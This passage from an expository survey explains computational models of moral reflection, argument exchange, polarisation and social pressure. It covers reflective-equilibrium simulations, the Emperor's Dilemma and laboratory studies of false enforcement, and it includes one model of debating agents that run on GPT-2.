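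Agents who change their tolerance face the same constraint. An agent who has already rejected YYNN cannot raise the tolerance to 0.5 to accommodate the murderer, because that would also include YYNN. These agents can also fail in a way specific to them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that an agent with a low tolerance who meets a run of cases that seem unacceptable may keep lowering it until the principle covers nothing, not even its own central case. The agent then rejects everything, which is consistent but doesn't amount to a considered moral view.

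### Ten people reflecting alone

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with ten agents who judge all 32 possible cases without ever talking to one another. They then counted how many different equilibria the ten had reached, from one if everybody agreed to ten if nobody did. They varied these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Usual response to a clash | Change the centre, change the tolerance, or pick any strategy at random |
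| How often an agent uses its usual response | 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 or 100% |
| Tolerance | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 |
| Share of cases that come with an intuition | 2, 4, 8, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 100% |
| Same central case at the start | Yes or no |
| Same order of cases | Yes or no |
| Agreement on which features matter most | Yes or no |
| Intuitions follow a necessary feature | Yes or no |

When the ten agents had little in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting from the same principle did the most to bring them together. Averaged over the other settings, the worst result with a shared starting principle was better than the best result with different ones. Many groups that started from the same principle still drifted apart, and agreement about which features matter most reduced this only a little. Agents who changed their tolerance stayed closer together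 than those who changed their centre, because an agent that never moves its centre has only four non-trivial principles to choose from.

There were few equilibria when agents had the same starting principle, habits for dealing with clashes, ranking of features, proportion of cases about which they had intuitions, and order of cases. Even with all five in common, total agreement was not guaranteed, and agents who chose their strategies at random did worst. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would have so much in common. More often than not, the agents' final principles did not substantially overlap.

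In the simulations, people who shared the same intuitions agreed less the more intuitions they had. Each intuition can produce a clash, and two people may respond to that clash differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried patterned intuitions, where a case could seem acceptable only if it had a certain feature. This increased agreement when only a few cases came with intuitions, but made no discernible difference once more than a tenth of them did.

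The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had traced disagreement that survives reflection to people's different starting points. Judging by the simulations, people may also reach different views from the same starting point because of the choices they make while reflecting.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter also argue that, because they designed the model to make equilibrium easy to reach, real people should do no better. Their argument is weakened by the rule that agents never reopen a case, which makes it easier for each agent to reach an equilibrium but also makes early differences between agents permanent. If Anna could withdraw her verdict on YYYN, she could join Ben. Baumgaertner and Lassiter recognise that agents who are sure to settle individually are less likely to settle on the same view. So their result may not hold for people who change their minds about old cases.

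### Whether reflection brings people closer

Agents in the model of Beisbart and colleagues can change their minds about anything, but doing so makes them less faithful to their initial commitments. Freivogel used the model to test how far agents with different initial commitments converge. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences, and paired each with two random sets of initial commitments. He counted only runs that ended in full equilibrium, where the agent has the highest possible score and a theory that implies all of its commitments and nothing else. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those led to exactly one. In 2,444 pairs, both agents had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) it was the same one.

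Reflection made two agents' views easier to combine, though it did not generally lead them to a single view. Freivogel calls two views compatible if one person could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterwards. Part of this rise comes from agents resolving their own contradictions, because a view that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other view. A second measure, which compares views sentence by sentence, rose only slightly.

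Freivogel attributes the gain largely to systematicity. Agents who want a theory with few principles and many implications have fewer theories to choose from, so they choose compatible ones more often. Extra runs with other weights support this: 57% of pairs ended up compatible when systematicity had a weight of 0.55, compared with 23% when it had a weight of 0.10. This is a reason to expect more agreement among people who like simple theories, but not evidence that the theories they agree on are correct.

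Some critics fear that reflective equilibrium could justify any view. To test this, Freivogel took 30 of the random structures and started agents from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments in each. In a typical structure, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they produced only 22 different views. Reflection therefore rules out most combinations of beliefs but no single belief, since in all 30 structures every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation in another. A person with sufficiently unusual starting commitments could thus reach a coherent defence of practically any one verdict, including a cruel one.

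These findings sound more hopeful than Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, but the two studies hardly contradict each other, because they differ in what they measured and where their agents started. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted identical principles among ten agents, while Freivogel mostly compared agents two at a time and gave credit for partial agreement. If pairs match about a quarter of the time, ten agents will rarely all match, and Freivogel expects larger groups to do worse. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents also began with the same principle, so they could only move apart. Freivogel's pairs began with random commitments, 93% of them incompatible, so they had a lot of room to move closer.

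The rest of the difference comes from the agents. Freivogel's agents can undo an early judgement, and the order of cases can't affect them because they consider everything at once. They also prefer simple theories, which draws them towards the same few theories. In the other model, every principle consists of a centre and a tolerance, so all principles are equally simple and a preference for simplicity can't draw agents together. Nobody has yet varied these features one by one in a single model, so we can't say how much each contributes.

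The exact percentages should be treated with caution. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four variants of the model Freivogel used. The model's behaviour depended so much on details such as the weights and the number of sentences that they declined to draw a general conclusion about how well the variants perform.

### Agreeing on justice for different reasons

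Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different moral and religious doctrines each find reasons within their own doctrine to accept one political conception of justice. He assumed that each doctrine would have to support the shared conception. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse 2024) treats that assumption as something to test.

Lohse adapted the model of Beisbart and colleagues so that agents change their commitments one sentence at a time. No real citizen could compare all possible sets of commitments, since just 20 sentences and their negations allow about 3.5 billion. The simulated debate has 17 sentences: four moral doctrines, 12 everyday moral judgements and one political conception. Agents start with random everyday judgements and no view on the political conception. Lohse ran 70,000 simulations, varying how the doctrines bear on the political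 conception.

On average, agents ended up accepting the political conception in 34.7% of runs. The share was 74.5% when all four doctrines implied the conception and, as one would expect, zero when all four contradicted it. More worryingly for Rawls, it was also zero when all four were neutral. This fits the view that doctrines must actively support the conception, not just be neutral towards it.

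The zero for neutral doctrines follows from the model's set-up, however, because the political conception is connected only to the doctrines. If they are all neutral, accepting it cannot support an agent's other beliefs. Real citizens also have convictions about political matters, such as whether the state may jail its critics, and these could lead them directly to a conception of justice. Lohse proposes adding such judgements next. Another proposal is to let the simulated citizens consider several political conceptions, as real ones do, instead of only one, which may lower acceptance.

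Lohse's results thus concern a narrower kind of agreement, on a single sentence, and how often it occurs depends on the logical connections the modeller draws. The rates are also for individual agents, so a rate of 74.5% doesn't mean that 74.5% of societies would reach a consensus.

### Learning from other people's verdicts

So far, every agent has reflected alone. *Precedent and Interpersonal Convergence in the Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) describes a model in which agents with a central case and a tolerance also respond to precedents, the verdicts that others have reached. It compares an empty network, where agents hear no one else, with a ring where each hears two others, a network where each hears four, and a complete network where each hears everyone. More connections made convergence on one equilibrium more likely but did not guarantee it.

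People could listen to each other and still differ. Suppose Ben moves his centre to NYYY and announces that the lie to the murderer is acceptable. Anna may take his verdict seriously and move her own centre to YNYY, which also covers the case. They now agree about the murderer but disagree about six other cases. Anna learns from the precedent what Ben decided but not why, and an exchange of reasons might have revealed the difference.

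Precedent can also spread a mistake. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point to courts, which follow earlier rulings, and to teachers who tell students which verdict on a thought experiment is most widely accepted. Both practices help people agree. But if Anna announces the first verdict on the murderer case and the others defer to her, the whole group may condemn the lie because she happened to think of a selfish lie first.

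## Modelling the exchange of arguments

In argument-communication models, agents pass on reasons instead of verdicts, and each agent's view is the balance of the reasons it accepts. Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache published the first agent-based model of this kind in 2013, according to *Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias* (2024). They wanted to explain how a group can split into two opposing camps even though its members only persuade one another and never push one another away.

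### Six arguments about a punishment

Suppose a town is debating the death penalty, and six arguments are in circulation.

- For: it deters murderers, it stops a murderer from killing again, and it comforts victims' families.
- Against: courts sometimes convict innocent people, the penalty falls mostly on the poor, and it brutalises the officials who carry it out.

Each argument a person accepts counts +1 if it is for the penalty and −1 if it is against, so their view lies between −3 and +3. Ben accepts the first two arguments for the penalty and the argument against it about innocent people, which puts him at +1. Carl accepts all three arguments for the penalty and none against, so he is at +3.

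Banisch and Olbrich use a very simple rule for conversation. The speaker picks one argument at random and says whether they accept it, and the listener copies them. If Carl picks the comfort of victims' families, Ben accepts a third argument for the penalty and moves to +2. If Carl later picks the conviction of innocent people, he says he doesn't believe it happens. Ben drops his only objection and arrives at +3. His view has hardened partly because he gained a reason and partly because he lost one. (In Mäs and Flache's original, agents can hold only so many arguments, so gaining one means losing another.)

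Most of what Carl says changes nothing, because he and Ben already agree about four of the six arguments. Ben needs nine exchanges on average to match him. If Ben spoke instead, Carl would move down towards +1. On average, the listener moves one-sixth of the way towards the speaker's view, so the rule resembles a slow version of averaging.

A single conversation can go very differently, though. Suppose Anna is also at +1, but she accepts deterrence, the comfort of families and the unfairness to the poor. Two people at +1 would never move each other under averaging, but here Anna can give Ben the argument about families and talk him out of the one about innocent people. He ends up at +3, further from neutral than either of them began. She could just as easily have moved him towards opposition.

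### Why free mixing ends in agreement and homophily in two camps

Suppose anyone may talk to anyone. When a person who accepts an argument, such as the one about deterrence, meets one who doesn't, either is equally likely to be the speaker, so the argument is as likely to gain a supporter as to lose one. The number of supporters drifts up and down until everybody accepts the argument or nobody does. It then stays fixed, because nobody is left who disagrees. Once this has happened to all six arguments, everybody accepts the same ones and holds the same view. *Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation* (2024) proves for a closely related model that a group without homophily always reaches consensus.

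Chance determines which consensus the town reaches. If half the town accepts each argument at the start, each argument is as likely to end up accepted by everyone as by no one. There are 64 possible sets of accepted arguments, of which 22 favour the penalty, 22 oppose it and 20 are balanced. A large town that mixes freely will therefore end up unanimously for the penalty about a third of the time and unanimously against it about as often, even with the same people and arguments.

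Now suppose people listen only to those whose view matches their own exactly. The only way to be at +3 is to accept every argument for the penalty and none against it, so people at +3 have nothing new to tell each other and stay there. But 20 different combinations of arguments put a person at 0, and 15 put a person at +1, so people in the middle usually have something new to tell each other, and they keep shifting until they reach one end or the other. The two groups no longer talk, even though the people at −3 know every argument that those at +3 lack.

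Banisch and Olbrich ran a version with 1,000 agents and two policies, in which agents listened only to others whose views on the first policy were close enough to their own. The population split into two camps when agents listened to others up to two points away on the seven-point scale, and moved towards a moderate consensus when the limit was three points. In models where agents average numerical opinions, a very narrow limit usually breaks the population into many small clusters, but here even the narrowest limit produced two camps.

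The agents also split over the second policy, although nobody chose conversation partners based on their views about it, because four of the facts counted in favour of one policy and against the other. In another run, 1,000 agents discussed nuclear power, coal and renewables using only five arguments, and ended in three groups that could no longer influence one another. The largest group, with 471 agents, strongly supported renewables and opposed the other two technologies. All the agents valued the facts alike, so they divided only because they believed different ones.

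Some splits are temporary. In a run with two loosely related policies and a more permissive threshold, the population had clearly polarised after 500 rounds, but after 3,000 rounds its views looked much as they had at the start. Enough moderates had remained to carry arguments between the groups. A modeller who stopped at round 500 would have mistaken the split for an equilibrium.

*Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation* adds that a larger stock of arguments favours consensus, probably because each argument then shifts a view only slightly and people can't drift to the extremes by chance. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) shows that people can form two lasting camps even without homophily if they more readily accept arguments that fit their present view. In *Rational social and political polarization* (2019), Singer, Bramson and colleagues get a similar result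 from agents who have limited memory and keep the reasons that fit together best. They argue that this is rational given the memory limit.

### Policies that depend on one another

People often debate several policies at once, and the merit of one may depend on the others. Shugars's model of such debates draws on the NK framework, as Waldherr, Hilbert and González-Bailón explain in *Worlds of Agents*. In that framework, N is the number of yes-or-no choices and K is the number of other choices that affect the value of each one.

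A small example (not one of Shugars's) shows why connected policies are hard to get right. A council is considering whether to abolish short prison sentences and whether to hire more probation officers.

| Short prison sentences | More probation officers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | No | 5 |
| Keep | Yes | 4 |
| Abolish | No | 2 |
| Abolish | Yes | 9 |

If the council starts with neither reform and considers one change at a time, it will reject both. Extra officers would have too little to do, and abolition alone would leave offenders unsupervised. The council stays at 5, although adopting both reforms would bring it to 9, and every member may sincerely agree that each reform on its own would make things worse.

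Shugars studies three familiar ways deliberation can fail, all of which could affect the council. Its members may lack the cognitive capacity to think about both reforms together. They may belong to opposing factions. They may also judge other people's views badly, dismissing a good proposal because of who made it or accepting a bad one too easily.

The example suggests why factions might soften the effect of limited capacity, as they seemed to in the simulations. If everybody on the council favours the present arrangement and can weigh only one change at a time, they never consider the combination worth 9. If an opposing faction already favours both reforms, the council only has to compare 9 with 5, and nobody needs to work out how the reforms interact. Shugars concludes that people with different views can reach good outcomes if they are willing to talk and learn from one another. Spiekermann,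 in *Modelling Deliberative Exchange*, uses the same framework and conjectures that combining other people's ideas works better than copying them. In the table, for example, if one faction wants only abolition and the other wants only the officers, adopting either programme alone makes things worse, but combining them gives the best result.

This is consistent with the damage that camps do in Banisch and Olbrich's model, because Shugars's factions start far apart but keep talking, whereas Banisch and Olbrich's camps have stopped. The benefit also depends on people recognising a better programme. The council's two factions would have to score the four programmes in roughly the same way, and in many moral disputes opposing sides would not.

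### Agreement that full information would undo

*Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) models groups whose members have conflicting stakes. In a hiring committee of six, for example, three members might want a strong researcher and three a strong teacher. Candidate A is the best researcher, B is the best teacher, and C is decent at both.

There are 30 arguments for each candidate. Their weights vary, but each candidate's arguments initially add up to 1. The modellers then adjust the weights using a number d, between 0 and 1, which measures how far the two sides' interests diverge. They multiply the weight of every argument for A by 1 + d and of every argument for B by 1 − d for members who want a researcher, and do the reverse for members who want a teacher. Arguments for C count the same for everybody. If d is 0.6, a member who wants a researcher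 and knows all 90 arguments scores A at 1.6, C at 1 and B at 0.4. A member who wants a teacher and knows all the arguments scores A at 0.4, C at 1 and B at 1.6.

With full information, then, the two sides never agree. But each member starts with only 15 randomly drawn arguments, and may be wrong about which candidate they would prefer. The members take turns passing arguments to one another until all six have the same favourite or agreement becomes impossible. If they reach a consensus, each member believes, based on the arguments they have heard, that the chosen candidate is the best one for them, so nobody is compromising.

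The members argue in one of two styles. Advocates tend to argue for whichever candidate they currently prefer. Diplomats do the same, except that they never argue for the candidate their listener ranks last. Both choose with some randomness:

probability of arguing for a candidate = exp(2q) / sum of exp(2q) over the candidates they consider

where q is the speaker's current score for the candidate. Stein and colleagues illustrate the setup with a small set of six arguments. Suppose that Anna's share of them gives A 0.38, B 0 and C 1.00, while Ben's gives A 0.57, B 1.15 and C 0. As an advocate, Anna argues for C with a probability of 0.70. As a diplomat she can't mention C, because Ben ranks C last, so she probably argues for A. But Ben ranks C last only because he hasn't heard a single argument for C, and Anna's tact keeps it that way.

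The table gives the share of groups that reached a consensus, out of 1,000 runs for each combination.

| Style | Interests diverge a little (d = 0.2) | Interests diverge a lot (d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

Tact helps people agree when their interests are far apart. Most members then start out with a fairly accurate idea of what they want. Advocates reinforce their own side's preference until the discussion is deadlocked. Diplomats can't argue for A or B to people who rank that option last, so they talk about C, and sometimes everyone comes to believe that C is best.

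When people's interests differ only a little, their first impressions depend mostly on which arguments they happen to hold. If a majority happens to advocate one candidate, it soon converts the rest. Diplomats fail here because nearly every candidate is somebody's last choice, and that person never hears the arguments for that candidate.

Other changes to the setup support this explanation. With more arguments in circulation, members know their own interests better at the start, so diplomats agree more often and advocates less often. In larger groups each member holds fewer arguments, and the effects reverse. The pattern also holds when a decision needs only a majority of four or five. Mixed groups mostly agree at rates between those of the two pure types, but when interests diverge moderately, two diplomats and four advocates agree more often than a group of either type alone. The diplomats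 bring up C, and the advocates are willing to argue for it to members who don't want to hear it.

Stein and colleagues do not say whether consensus or disagreement is better. In a health crisis, any decision may be better than none, while people who can easily find other partners may lose little by disagreeing. If a good consensus must survive full information, every consensus in the model fails. Some are still more acceptable than others, since agreement on C gives everyone their second choice, while agreement on A gives half the committee their last.

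The model's agents find out what is good for themselves, as landlords and tenants might when they debate rent control. The model fits less well when people ask what would be fair to both sides, because its scores do not represent fairness.

### Moral choices as signs of political identity

People also show others which side they are on by what they say about a moral question. Banisch and Olbrich modelled a simple version of this, in which agents listen only to those who share their belief about one fact, such as whether carbon emissions cause global warming. This restriction alone generally did not polarise the population.

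*Simulating Political Polarization as a Function of Uncertain Inference* (Pedersen and Moore, 2023) goes further and leaves out arguments altogether. About 1,900 agents occupy a grid. Each has a permanent political identity, liberal or conservative, which the others can't see, and places a weight from 0 to 5 on each of five values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The starting weights come from survey data in which liberals put care and fairness well above the rest, while conservatives rate all five about equally.

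In each round, an agent compares its last five moral choices with those of its neighbours. In the runs that Pedersen and Moore report, it treats a neighbour as part of its group if their records differ in at most three of the five choices. Neighbours who pass this test in two consecutive rounds shift the agent's weights towards the values they have been choosing.

Occasionally an agent faces a dilemma between two values, such as loyalty and fairness. If its weights for them differ by more than 0.3, it picks the one with the greater weight. Otherwise it is conflicted and either copies its own side, picks at random or disengages (acts without regard to either value). Choosing a value generally strengthens it and weakens the rejected one, while disengaging weakens both. An agent moves if fewer than five of its eight neighbouring spaces hold agents it regards as its own, and it may also move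 after a conflict.

The agents quickly sorted themselves by identity, although they could only guess at it and their values could change. Extending the runs from 100 to 300 rounds made no difference. Liberal agents formed larger and more uniform clusters than conservative agents, which were conflicted more often, copied their own side less and disengaged more.

Much of the contrast between liberals and conservatives comes from the starting weights. Conservative agents start with five weights that lie close together, so they often face two values within 0.3 of each other, which makes them more conflicted almost by definition. Pedersen and Moore say that this kind of result was inevitable in an earlier model, where values never changed. Their own agents' values can change, but the agents start with the same difference. The sorting is more informative, because it happened even though almost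 all the agents saw each dilemma in the same terms and agents from the other side could influence them. However, Pedersen and Moore report results for only one of the four levels of tolerance they tried, the one at which agents guessed identities best.

The model suggests that people may dismiss an argument because of which side they think it comes from. If Carl takes "courts convict innocent people" as a sign that Ben is on the other side, he may stop listening before considering whether the claim is true.

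### Arguments in plain English

In the models above, an argument is a number on a list that the modeller wrote in advance. *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (Betz, 2022) took an early step towards real arguments by giving agents English posts about legalising drugs. The agents ran on GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is very weak by present standards.

The handful of posts an agent keeps in view determines its opinion. The program adds a phrase like "all in all" to the posts, then uses GPT-2 to score how unexpected a continuation supporting legalisation would be, and how unexpected one opposing it would be. The opinion is the score for opposition divided by the sum of the two scores. If opposition scores 15 and support scores 10, the opinion is 0.6, which leans towards legalisation.

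At first the agents only passed on posts that people had written for an online debating site. The results resembled those of the older models. When agents shared posts at random, 6% of the agents ended up in a cluster of similar opinions, compared with over 70% under homophily. Homophily led some groups to split in two and others to agree. Betz notes that the runs with homophily had still not settled after 150 rounds, when they ended.

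Betz then let the agents write their own posts, and how they wrote affected the debates more than how they chose what to read. When GPT-2 generated only the most likely wording, more than 70% of the debates ended in full consensus, with or without homophily. When it was allowed less likely wording, fewer than 2% did. An agent's own posts could even lead it to abandon its position. One agent that had strongly favoured legalisation wrote a post predicting that it would lead to violent crime. Within two rounds, the agent's opinion had fallen from 0.64 to 0.49 as that post and similar ones replaced the arguments in favour.

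Betz tested only one topic, and GPT-2 does not generate arguments the way human debaters do. Still, the experiment exposes the older models' assumption that an argument everyone drops is lost for good. This is why free mixing always ends in agreement in the six-argument town. If people can think of a dropped argument again, or come up with a seventh, that agreement may not last.

### Premature agreement, polarisation and poor decisions

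Groups in these models can fail in three ways, which need different remedies. A group agrees prematurely if it settles on a view that its members would abandon after hearing the remaining arguments. It polarises if it splits into camps that no longer learn from each other. It makes a poor joint decision if it could have chosen something better by the modeller's standard, whether or not its members agree.

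Giving every agent every argument helps to distinguish premature agreement from polarisation. In the death penalty example, anyone who accepts all six arguments is at 0, so the camps at −3 and +3 would disappear. On the hiring committee, full information would divide people who had agreed. For the council, the modeller also has to score the decision, because members who know everything about each reform separately may still miss the value of adopting both.

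More contact between camps can remedy one failure and make another worse. In Banisch and Olbrich's model, it keeps arguments circulating between the camps and can prevent a lasting split. But Stein and colleagues found that their groups generally reached consensus less often when members talked mainly to people like themselves. Mixing such groups more thoroughly would therefore tend to produce more agreement that would not hold if members had full information.

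## Modelling pressure to conform and to enforce rules

Arguments can change people's minds, but people also go along in public with rules they reject in private. Models of social pressure track who publicly obeys a rule, who speaks out against it, and who makes others obey.

### How many others must go first

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in exceed the costs. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model fits any yes-or-no choice whose costs depend on how many others make it, such as speaking out against a harsh punishment.

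Suppose ten people privately oppose a punishment, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak against it before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. In another group of ten with the same average threshold of 4.5, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9. The first five speak immediately, but the other five never do because each needs to hear nine people first.

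Replacing one person can change what a whole crowd does. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99, all of whom end up rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot stops at one rioter. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among peaceful people, although the two crowds are almost identical. Likewise, a community's silence about a cruel practice is poor evidence that its members approve of it.

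The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) the share who have acted by round t. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the group is in equilibrium when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds followed a normal distribution with an average of 25, and varied only how spread out they were. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number of rioters at equilibrium crept up to about six. Just past that point it jumped to nearly 100.

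Friendship can also affect whether someone joins in. In a crowd of 100 where 48 have acted, a person with a threshold of 50% holds back if they count everybody equally. If they count friends double, and 15 of their 20 friends have acted, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and they join in.

Outcomes in real groups may be less sensitive to small changes in the group than this suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can reduce that sensitivity. In the crowd that stops at one rioter, for example, one more person acting on impulse would restart the cascade.

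### Why people enforce a rule they reject

Threshold models can explain why people obey a rule they dislike, but not why they would punish others for breaking it. Centola and colleagues built the Emperor's Dilemma, a model named after Hans Christian Andersen's tale of the naked emperor, to propose that people enforce the rule to look sincere. True believers despise those who obey only to fit in, and people who are pretending tend to overestimate how easily others can tell. Rebuking a rule-breaker is an easy way to seem genuine. In witch hunts, for example, the accused could save themselves by naming their neighbours.

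Each agent in the model is either a true believer in the rule or a disbeliever, and has a strength of conviction, S. It decides whether to obey the rule, and also whether to press its neighbours to obey, press them to disobey, or leave them alone. The pressure on an agent to obey is

pressure = (neighbours pressing for obedience − neighbours pressing for disobedience) / all neighbours

The decisions then follow these formulas:

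- A disbeliever obeys if pressure > S.
- A disbeliever who obeys also enforces the rule if pressure > S + K, where K is the cost of enforcing.
- An agent that acts on its own belief presses others to do the same if S × W > K, where W is the share of its neighbours who are acting against that belief.

In the main version, 1,000 agents occupy a grid, each with eight neighbours. True believers have a conviction of 1 and always obey. Disbelievers' convictions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.38, and K is 0.125, equivalent to one neighbour in eight. At the start, all agents act on their own beliefs and nobody enforces anything.

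Suppose Ben is a disbeliever with a conviction of 0.2. If one neighbour enforces the rule, the pressure is 0.125 and Ben ignores it. Two enforcers bring it to 0.25, so he obeys. Three bring it to 0.375, which is more than 0.2 + 0.125, so he starts enforcing a rule he opposes.

The formulas also make resistance weak. A disbeliever with a conviction below 0.125 never presses others to disobey, even if every neighbour obeys, and about a third of disbelievers have convictions that low.

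### Why seeing less of the group helps a bad rule

Whether a few believers can impose the rule depends on where they are and how far people can see. The table compares three arrangements of five believers among 995 disbelievers.

| Arrangement | Pressure on the disbelievers near them at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | About 0.005 | The rule fails |
| People see eight neighbours, believers scattered | Usually 0.125 | The rule fails |
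| People see eight neighbours, believers side by side | Up to 0.375 or more | Nearly everyone obeys and enforces |

When everyone sees everyone, five enforcers out of nearly 1,000 are too few to make anyone else enforce. A lone believer in a small neighbourhood can make some neighbours obey, but none of them will enforce, because enforcing takes a pressure above 0.125. If there are three believers in a row, a disbeliever next to the middle one feels a pressure of 0.375, which is enough to turn about two-thirds of disbelievers into enforcers. The new enforcers add to the pressure on their own neighbours, and the rule spreads outwards. Eventually the believers see so much obedience that they stop enforcing, and the disbelievers maintain the rule without them.

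Universal enforcement is an equilibrium even when everyone can see everyone else, since nobody would want to be the only one to disobey. But a group that starts with almost everyone disobeying cannot reach that equilibrium, which a modeller who only listed the equilibria would miss.

Adding true believers can weaken the rule. They enforce it only while enough of their neighbours disobey, whereas insincere followers enforce it more as the pressure grows. When a very large number of believers are scattered through the population, they see obedience all around them and stop pressuring the remaining dissenters. Centola and colleagues found conditions in which five believers achieved what 500 could not. Believers who are clustered together stay effective as their numbers grow, because those at the edge of the cluster always have disbelievers as neighbours.

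The rule can also collapse when people start to believe in it. In one version, disbelievers who enforced the rule for long enough came to accept it, starting with those whose convictions were weakest. These converts no longer had any disbelief to hide, so they stopped enforcing, which allowed others to stop too. In a typical run, everyone except the original believers was enforcing the rule by round 80. Support fell steeply around round 560, and by round 600 two-thirds of the population refused to obey.

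When Centola and colleagues replaced more than 1% of local ties with random ones, cascades became smaller and rarer, and above 10% they stopped altogether. Diseases and rumours, by contrast, usually spread more easily when ties link distant neighbourhoods. With local ties, two agents two squares apart in a row share three of their eight neighbours, so enforcement around one puts strong pressure on the other. Random ties reduce that overlap. They also expose agents to a more representative sample of the population, in which support for the rule is rare.

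Close-knit groups do not always misjudge one another. Centola and colleagues mention a 2003 study of vegetarian housing cooperatives by James Kitts, who found that local contact gave people a more accurate picture of the norm because they admitted to close friends that they broke the rules. The model's agents never confide in anyone. However, adding as many fanatical opponents as believers did not stop the model's cascades, and when agents' decisions were partly random, cascades could start with no believers at all.

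### Evidence that people enforce what they doubt

Merdes (2017), in *Growing Unpopular Norms*, objects that false enforcement is a very specific mechanism and hard to detect, and that none of the empirical studies reviewed in the paper offers evidence of it. Merdes favours pluralistic ignorance as the mechanism, in which people misjudge what others think because everyone's behaviour hides their views. American prison guards, for instance, greatly underestimated how liberal their colleagues were.

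In Cristina Bicchieri's model, a group can adopt a rule that most of its members oppose, even without enforcement. Trendsetters act first, on their own preferences, and conformists then copy what looks like the majority. If 70% of people oppose a rule and three randomly chosen trendsetters go first, at least two of them will favour the rule about 22% of the time, and the conformists will follow them.

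The two explanations suggest different remedies. Under pluralistic ignorance, learning what others really think can be enough to end the norm. Before Israel's 1992 election, private opinion moved towards returning territory, but people's perception of the political climate hardly changed until the secret ballot revealed the shift. However, if people enforce the norm to look sincere, they are likely to attack the first person who speaks up, even if they privately agree.

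Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested for this in the laboratory. They gave 52 students three samples of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, one of them with vinegar added. Before rating the samples, the students saw the ratings of four other tasters, who were simulated by a computer. These tasters rated one of the two good samples highly and the identical one far lower. A sixth taster, also simulated, then rated the two the same. Finally, the students graded everyone's tasting ability, half of them in public and half in private.

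Just over half the students went along with the group and rated the second sample below the first. These students graded the dissenter lower than the tasters who had agreed with the group when they graded in public, but higher when they graded in private. Students who had not gone along with the group favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

In another experiment, 76 students graded a deliberately unintelligible essay supposedly written by a Harvard philosopher. With an A as 4 and a B as 3, the average grade was 1.56 in private and 2.73 in public after four favourable reviews. Again, students who had gone along with the group gave a dissenter lower grades in public, but in private they graded the dissenter about the same as the others.

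Enforcement also made praise seem more sincere. Another 45 students read about someone who had publicly praised the essay, and guessed that person's private opinion of it. On average, they guessed 7.73 out of 10 if the person had also criticised a dissenter's competence, and 6.31 if not. Public enforcement can therefore make a norm look more popular than it is.

These experiments support the Emperor's Dilemma's assumption about individuals, but not the cascade itself. In a pilot, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar sample and the students refused to go along, which suggests that people need some doubt about their own judgement before they will give in to mild pressure. The students gave up nothing by enforcing, and a bad grade for a wine harmed nobody. Willer and colleagues expect false enforcement to be less common when enforcers have to give something up, but think it could be stronger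 in groups whose approval people depend on.

### Punishment that upholds a wasteful rule

People may also enforce a harmful rule sincerely. Economists often study cooperation with a game in which players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. If players can punish one another, they usually contribute more and the group gains. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) changed the payoffs so that contributing did not benefit the group.

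In the experiment, 232 students played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 30 units of money and could contribute up to 20. In the harmful version, each unit contributed paid 0.2 units to every player, so the group lost a fifth of what it contributed. If all four contributed 20, each got back 16. In the neutral version, each unit paid 0.25 to every player and the group broke even. In half the groups, players could also pay 1 unit to deduct 3 from another player.

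| Version | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Neutral | 1.6 | 5.6 |

In the harmful version, the extra contributions cost each player an average of 10.8 units over the game, excluding the cost of punishment. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it. Players could not easily retaliate because they did not learn who had punished them and the program reassigned everyone's labels each round.

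In a second experiment, 115 people rated how appropriate each contribution was and were paid if they matched the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was best for the group. Thirty of the 115 had first seen the record of a harmful game with punishment, and those who had seen more punishment tended to rate contributing nothing as more inappropriate. Punishment may therefore make a rule look more widely accepted, although groups that punished a lot may have differed in other ways.

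The punishers could well have been sincere. A contribution helps the other three players at the giver's expense, so it looks generous, and a player who gives nothing seems to be taking advantage. Abbink and colleagues could not tell whether players were following a social norm or their own moral convictions. The rule had limited influence, since players in the harmful version contributed only 3.4 of a possible 20 units. Rewards can also sustain such a rule. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, found that wasteful contributions also rose when players could reward one another.

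### Agreeing to live by a shared rule

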